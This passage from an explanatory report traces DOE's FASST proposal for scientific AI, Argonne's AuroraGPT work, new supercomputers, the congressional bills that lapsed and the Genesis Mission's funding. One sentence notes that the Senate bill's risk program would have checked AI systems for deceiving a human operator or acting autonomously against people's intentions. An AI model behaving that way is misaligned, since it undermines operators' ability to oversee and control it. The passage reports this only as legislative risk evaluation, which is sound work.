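Stevens told the Senate that building this capability would take "a project of similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project." When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he said the United States had spent two billion dollars on the atomic bomb and had employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction. Two billion dollars then is about $35 billion in 2024 prices.

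FASST as Stevens sketched it was much smaller than the Manhattan Project. Its 2,000 additional staff would have been less than a sixtieth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,000. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the 125,000 were building and running factories, while FASST would have bought its chips from companies whose workers are not counted. The $12 billion over five years in the Senate bill written to fund FASST comes to about a third of the Manhattan Project's cost. Stevens told ASCAC only that FASST would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that a Senate roadmap proposed for all non-defense AI research, a ceiling too high to give much idea of FASST's cost.

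His testimony also describes the Manhattan Project as teams of thousands of scientists and engineers, working at centers across the country to finish something very difficult in a short time. FASST resembles that description. But he also asked senators for similar "investment", and nothing he later showed ASCAC was that large. GovCIO Media & Research reports that he has more recently compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency, which is easier to defend than a comparison in investment.

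### What Argonne has built since

Stevens is the principal investigator of AuroraGPT, the closest thing to a trial of his plan. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes the project as a pilot for the kind of general-purpose scientific model envisioned in FASST. Argonne pays for it from its internal research funds. The project set out to build models ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. It has eight working groups, for jobs such as data, training, evaluation and safety. Stevens showed ASCAC this organization as an example of what one model requires.

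So far the team has trained a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens, and the facility reports that it cut one step in preparing the data from about an hour to two minutes. Slides from a later Argonne talk, *AuroraGPT: Training Foundation Models on Supercomputers*, show a two-billion-parameter model training stably through seven trillion tokens. By the rule of six, each run took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, around 1/1,400 of what Stevens's trillion-parameter example needs. A machine sustaining 10 exaflops could complete either run in under two and a half hours. The project has given Argonne software, datasets and experience of training on Aurora, but it has not tested whether a laboratory can build a model of the size FASST called for.

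Researchers at Argonne mostly use other people's models, which is how Stevens had suggested that application developers begin. By September 2025, the lab's inference service offered about 30 models, including ones from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, and four versions of AuroraGPT. Thakur reported that the service had handled 8.7 million requests, though only people at Argonne and users of its computing facility could log in. It now runs on Aurora and two smaller machines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026).

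The computers have grown much faster than the models. In October 2025, DOE announced two Nvidia machines for Argonne, Equinox with 10,000 GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. Nvidia gave their combined speed as 2,200 AI exaflops, more than twice Stevens's target for 2030. By May 2026, Buck was describing Solstice as a machine with a newer generation of chips and 5,000 exaflops by itself. These numbers are hard to compare with Stevens's because they probably use different arithmetic:

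| Machine or target | Exaflops | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, peak for simulation | 1.98 | 64-bit |
| Aurora, peak for AI | 29 | 16-bit |
| Stevens's target for 2030 | 1,000 | Not stated |
| Equinox and Solstice, as announced in 2025 | 2,200 | Not stated, probably 4-bit or 8-bit |
| Solstice, as described in May 2026 | 5,000 | Not stated |

According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*, the 2,200-exaflop figure is "almost certainly" for 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. That is 20 petaflops per GPU, more than 40 times the 16-bit peak of one of Aurora's. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed, so if the figure is for 4-bit numbers, the two machines would reach about 550 exaflops at 16 bits. The total would be half that if Nvidia also counted operations that a chip can skip because one of the numbers is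 zero, as chipmakers' headline figures often do. Stevens's baseline of 20 exaflops for the existing machines suggests that he was thinking in 16-bit terms. At 16 bits, Equinox and Solstice as first announced would exceed his target for 2028 but fall well short of the one for 2030.

DOE could not have bought machines this quickly in its usual way. In *To Meld A.I. With Supercomputers, National Labs Are Picking Up the Pace* (New York Times, November 2025), Don Clark reported that government laboratories often took five years or more to develop a supercomputer suitable for AI. Clark also reported that Stevens had watched companies like Amazon, Microsoft and xAI install large systems in months. At the laboratories' old pace, work on a machine for fiscal 2028 would have had to start by 2023, before DOE had proposed FASST.

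The suppliers of the new machines are paying part of the cost, as Clark also reported. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes this as a new model of "shared investments and shared computing power" and credits it with bringing machines online sooner. Because the computing power is shared, scientists may not get all 2,200 exaflops. Nvidia said in May 2026 that Equinox was still "being stood up". *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, November 2026) reports that the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live was Oak Ridge's Lux.

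## What Congress and two administrations did with the proposal

Congress normally funds a program like FASST in two steps. An authorization creates the program and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and an appropriation then provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. Congress completed neither step for FASST. Two bills to authorize an AI program at DOE expired at the end of the Congress in which they were introduced, and later new funding went to the Genesis Mission.

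### The Senate hearing

Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, already favored a larger role for DOE when the committee met on September 7, 2023. The committee had authorized the exascale program, and Taylor reported that Manchin wanted Congress to build on programs like that "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies." This approach also suited the committee, which oversees DOE. But Manchin thought the department needed to plan its AI work better, and Deputy Secretary David Turk offered FASST as the plan.

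Stevens did not use the name FASST in his spoken testimony. According to Rev's transcript, he asked the country to commit the next decade to building the most powerful AI for science, energy and national security, which he said some might call "a super-intelligence for science." Nobody on the panel argued against the idea. Besides Turk and Stevens, the witnesses were Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built Frontier, and Anna Puglisi, who spoke mainly about Chinese espionage. The committee heard from no company that trained large AI models, so no witness was likely to suggest that industry could do the work instead.

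John Barrasso of Wyoming, the senior Republican, supported AI work at DOE but worried about who would do it. He said that more than 4,000 Chinese nationals who were not US residents worked at the laboratories as of 2021, and that the Chinese government could threaten their families to make them steal research. He also told Turk that 162 Chinese nationals had stolen sensitive material from Los Alamos. In his opening statement, he had made the weaker claim that China had targeted more than 160 researchers there, who had helped its military research after going home.

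Turk replied that DOE barred people who had joined foreign talent-recruitment programs and placed extra restrictions on six sensitive technologies, including AI. When Barrasso asked Stevens how his laboratory vetted people, Stevens described background checks and a long form that even visitors had to fill out. He thought the laboratories, one of which employed him, did "a quite good job." He also said that over 60 percent of computer science graduate students in the United States were born abroad, and that the country could not staff an advanced AI program without them.

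Senators also asked about problems that had little to do with FASST. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked about disinformation after the Maui wildfire, and Stevens recommended watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output so that software can recognize it. When Angus King of Maine asked whether Congress could require such labels, Stevens said the approach was flawed because developers abroad would ignore the law. He expected publishers would instead have to authenticate real recordings at the source. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked about detecting wildfires. Stevens said that AI often mistakes fog or a tractor's dust for smoke, and that combining camera images with lightning data would help.

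Manchin closed by saying that the senators were willing to invest a lot. "We just don't want to reinvent the wheel," he added. He did not name a sum, and neither Turk nor Stevens gave one in the hearing.

### A mandate without money

President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It gave DOE several jobs, including building testbeds for AI and assessing the security risks of AI models. According to AIP, Stevens told ASCAC the following May that the order gave the department a mandate to pursue FASST's goals, but only with existing appropriations. Only Congress could give DOE more money, so the department could start on FASST only by using funds it would otherwise have spent on something else. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the mandate.

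DOE formally announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at an AI exposition in Washington. Turk asked the audience to imagine a model "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry." The administration had already asked Congress for $455 million for AI at DOE in fiscal 2025. AIP reported that this was 53 percent more than the department had spent in fiscal 2023, which puts spending that year at about $300 million. The request covered DOE's AI projects generally, so only part of the increase would have funded new work.

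Divyansh Kaushik, the consultant who had praised FASST's ambition, told Axios that the $455 million was a starting point and that the initiative would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Even $20 billion over that period would be $4 billion a year, nearly nine times the request. A former congressional staffer whom the laboratories had briefed in 2023 told Axios that they had discussed funding at that level. The laboratories therefore seem to have had a rough cost in mind well before May 2024, when Stevens presented his plan to ASCAC without a cost estimate.

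Stevens said FASST would "fit" within $32 billion a year, a figure from a roadmap that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had released that month with a bipartisan group. The roadmap made recommendations but did not authorize FASST or provide any money. DOE's entire AI request was less than 1.5 percent of the sum the roadmap proposed.

### The bills to authorize an AI program

On July 10, 2024, Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the bill that came closest to Stevens's plan. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), or S. 4664, would have authorized FASST by name at $2.4 billion a year for five years. It listed the same four parts of the program as Stevens's slides. DOE would have had three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security. The bill counted any model with more than a trillion parameters as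 "frontier AI".

The bill would have given AI centers at eight or more national laboratories at least $30 million a year each, together at least a tenth of the annual total. DOE would also have run a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. The bill listed seven abilities to look for, such as helping to produce nuclear weapons information, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against people's intentions. The program would have given DOE much of the role in evaluating AI that Stevens wanted for it.

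The laboratories clearly influenced the bill, which required DOE's strategic plan for FASST to be consistent with the 2023 six-laboratory report, of which Stevens was a lead author. In their summary, published in Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), the sponsors also promised "a network of AI research clusters," as Stevens had in his testimony. But Turk had presented FASST to the same committee on behalf of the whole department, so these similarities don't show how much the senators took from Stevens himself.

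The bill also has sections on two topics that senators had raised at the hearing. Murkowski had asked whether AI could speed up permits, and King had asked about the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. The committee added a section on Barrasso's concern when it replaced the bill's whole text in November 2024. A House bill from that September, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), was much smaller and did not mention FASST by name.

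| | Senate bill as introduced | Senate bill as reported | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized for the AI program | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No sum | $300 million a year for fiscal 2025 to 2030 |
| Research centers | At least 8, with at least $30 million a year each | At least 8, with no minimum funding | At least 2 institutes |
| Workforce | At least 500 new researchers and 10 percent of the money | At least 500 new researchers | DOE may hire and train researchers |
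| AI risks | Program covering at least 7 kinds | Program covering at least 9 kinds | List of risks, and research on reducing them |
| Foreign visitors | Existing research security law | Counterintelligence advice and quarterly reports | Existing research security law |

The biggest change in the text the U.S. Senate committee reported was the removal of the $2.4 billion. Congress could still have appropriated money for FASST, but the bill no longer gave appropriators a target amount. This may have made the bill easier to support, because nobody had to vote for a $12 billion program. The committee also asked DOE to devote at least one center to applied energy, if practicable, and added two risks, including the risk that criminals or spies might compromise an AI system's data.

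The only money the bill still authorized was "such sums as may be necessary" for the new section on foreign visitors. Under that section, DOE's counterintelligence office would have advised the laboratories about risky visitors from countries such as China. The laboratories could have ignored the advice, but DOE would have had to tell Congress how often they did. The section did not cover foreign nationals employed by the laboratories or DOE, so it addressed only part of Barrasso's complaint.

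The House bill would have authorized $1.8 billion over six years, the same total as the Exascale Computing Project. It was closer to an ordinary research program, with awards open to universities, companies and other agencies as well as the laboratories. The House Science Committee approved the bill on September 25, 2024, according to Axios (2024), and the Senate committee approved S. 4664 on November 19. Neither bill went further, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) and its entry for the House bill. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Manchin, FASST's main supporter in the Senate, retired then too.

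### The first new money

Congress did not pass a regular fiscal 2025 spending bill for DOE. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's funding for most agencies through September, with no separate account for FASST. DOE could continue its existing AI research but did not receive the increase the Biden administration had requested.

The first new money came in July 2025, in the large tax and spending law that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 50404 gave DOE $150 million to work toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering, and another part of the law gave NNSA $115 million for AI. Both sums were appropriations, so DOE did not have to wait for a further law. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the $150 million was mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data, which was also the first part of Stevens's plan. The $150 million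 was a one-time sum, a sixteenth of the yearly amount that S. 4664 would originally have authorized.

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. At a hearing that December, House Science Committee chairman Babin (2025) said DOE leads the mission with the White House science office. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs it. The order directed DOE to build a platform that would use federal data to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents but, like Biden's order, provided no funding.

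Two weeks later, DOE announced more than $320 million in awards. Argonne got $30 million for ModCon, the models consortium that Stevens now directs, and four laboratories got $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which hosts data and models. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) lists 51 other projects, 14 in robotics and automation and 37 in preparing data and developing models. These would share the remaining $250 million or so, an average of about $5 million each.

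The awards drew on the July law and on DOE's other appropriations. Zhang found that DOE had first opened some of them to applicants in 2024, under Biden and before Genesis. The new administration was therefore building partly on earlier work, but this doesn't show that the older projects were part of FASST.

Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, told Gil at the December hearing that she was enthusiastic about Genesis but that the administration was undermining it. The administration had proposed a 7 percent cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2026 and canceled billions of dollars in grants. Genesis depends on the same budget, since most of its money comes from DOE's regular appropriations, including funds for work that the Office of Science already supported, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Some comes from the laboratories' internal research funds.

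When total spending stays about the same, spending more on Genesis leaves less for other research. In November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Large commitments and a small budget

The sums grew much larger in July 2026, but most of the total was not appropriated for Genesis. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments of research awards, datasets and the use of facilities from more than 15 agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and NASA. The White House did not say how much of the $5 billion was new money. An agency can count as a contributor by directing part of its existing budget to a Genesis project.

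Companies and charities had pledged over $800 million by then, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that industry pledges had reached $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is computing time and access to models, which is useful to researchers who need it, but DOE can't use computing credits to pay a physicist to clean up old data. A company's list price may also overstate what the credits cost it to provide.

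Gil told Axios that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals from researchers, two and a half times as many as for its next largest solicitation. The department had selected 297 projects by October 2026, so it turned down at least 94 percent (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The last round included 12 larger projects, which will share $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

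For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request. In November 2026, Senate appropriators released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices. That is slightly more than the $455 million the Biden administration requested for DOE's AI work in fiscal 2025, though the two figures cover different sets of projects. The draft's maximum is about a fifth of the yearly sum in the original S. 4664.

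Congress has not settled the final amount. DOE is operating at fiscal 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. He also wants a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent, because a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. A House bill to give the order the force of law had two Republican cosponsors and no Democratic ones, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025). Genesis has gone further than FASST, with awards, computers and hundreds of projects, but Congress has not authorized it either.

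### How Genesis differs from FASST

| Part | FASST as Stevens sketched it | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Data | DOE staff turn the laboratories' data into 1,000 trillion tokens | The American Science Cloud shares data, and research teams prepare more of it |
| Computing | DOE builds separate machines for training and inference | DOE shares new machines with their suppliers, and companies donate computing time |
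| Models | DOE trains foundation models for 11 areas | ModCon develops scientific models, and companies provide access to theirs |
| Applications | Laboratories adapt DOE's models to hundreds or thousands of jobs | Teams work on national challenges set with other agencies |
| Testing other developers' models | A task for DOE | Not among the challenges announced in July 2026 |

The data work has changed least. Gil told the House committee that DOE would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to prepare datasets, and a year later he said a huge amount of that work remained. He also promised to take AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering, which is nearly what Turk had said when he announced FASST. Gil made Stevens's argument about foreign competition more strongly, warning that an adversary who adopted AI first might become a thousand times better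 at research.

The two programs differ more in their models and computers. FASST's applications would eventually have run on models DOE had trained, whereas a Genesis team can use a company's model from the start. This spares DOE much of the cost of training but makes it more dependent on its suppliers. Genesis is also broader. One challenge uses veterans' health records to detect disease earlier, another involves searching 150 petabytes of NASA data, and a third is meant to speed up the design and certification of nuclear weapon components. Stevens included national security from the beginning, but his plan was for DOE's own missions and did not depend on a dozen other agencies.

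Genesis departs most clearly from S. 4664 by omitting the risk program. Several Genesis challenges use AI to guard against other people's weapons, for example by detecting biological threats and tracing nuclear material to its source. The Senate bill would also have had DOE study the dangers of AI systems themselves.

Stevens supports the new program and, through his position at ModCon, is one of the people responsible for carrying it out. This does not show that his advocacy led the Trump administration to launch it. ModCon also lacks resources on the scale he had proposed. At Argonne's average cost of about $330,000 per employee, its first $30 million would cover about 90 people for a year, slightly fewer than he thought a single foundation model would need.
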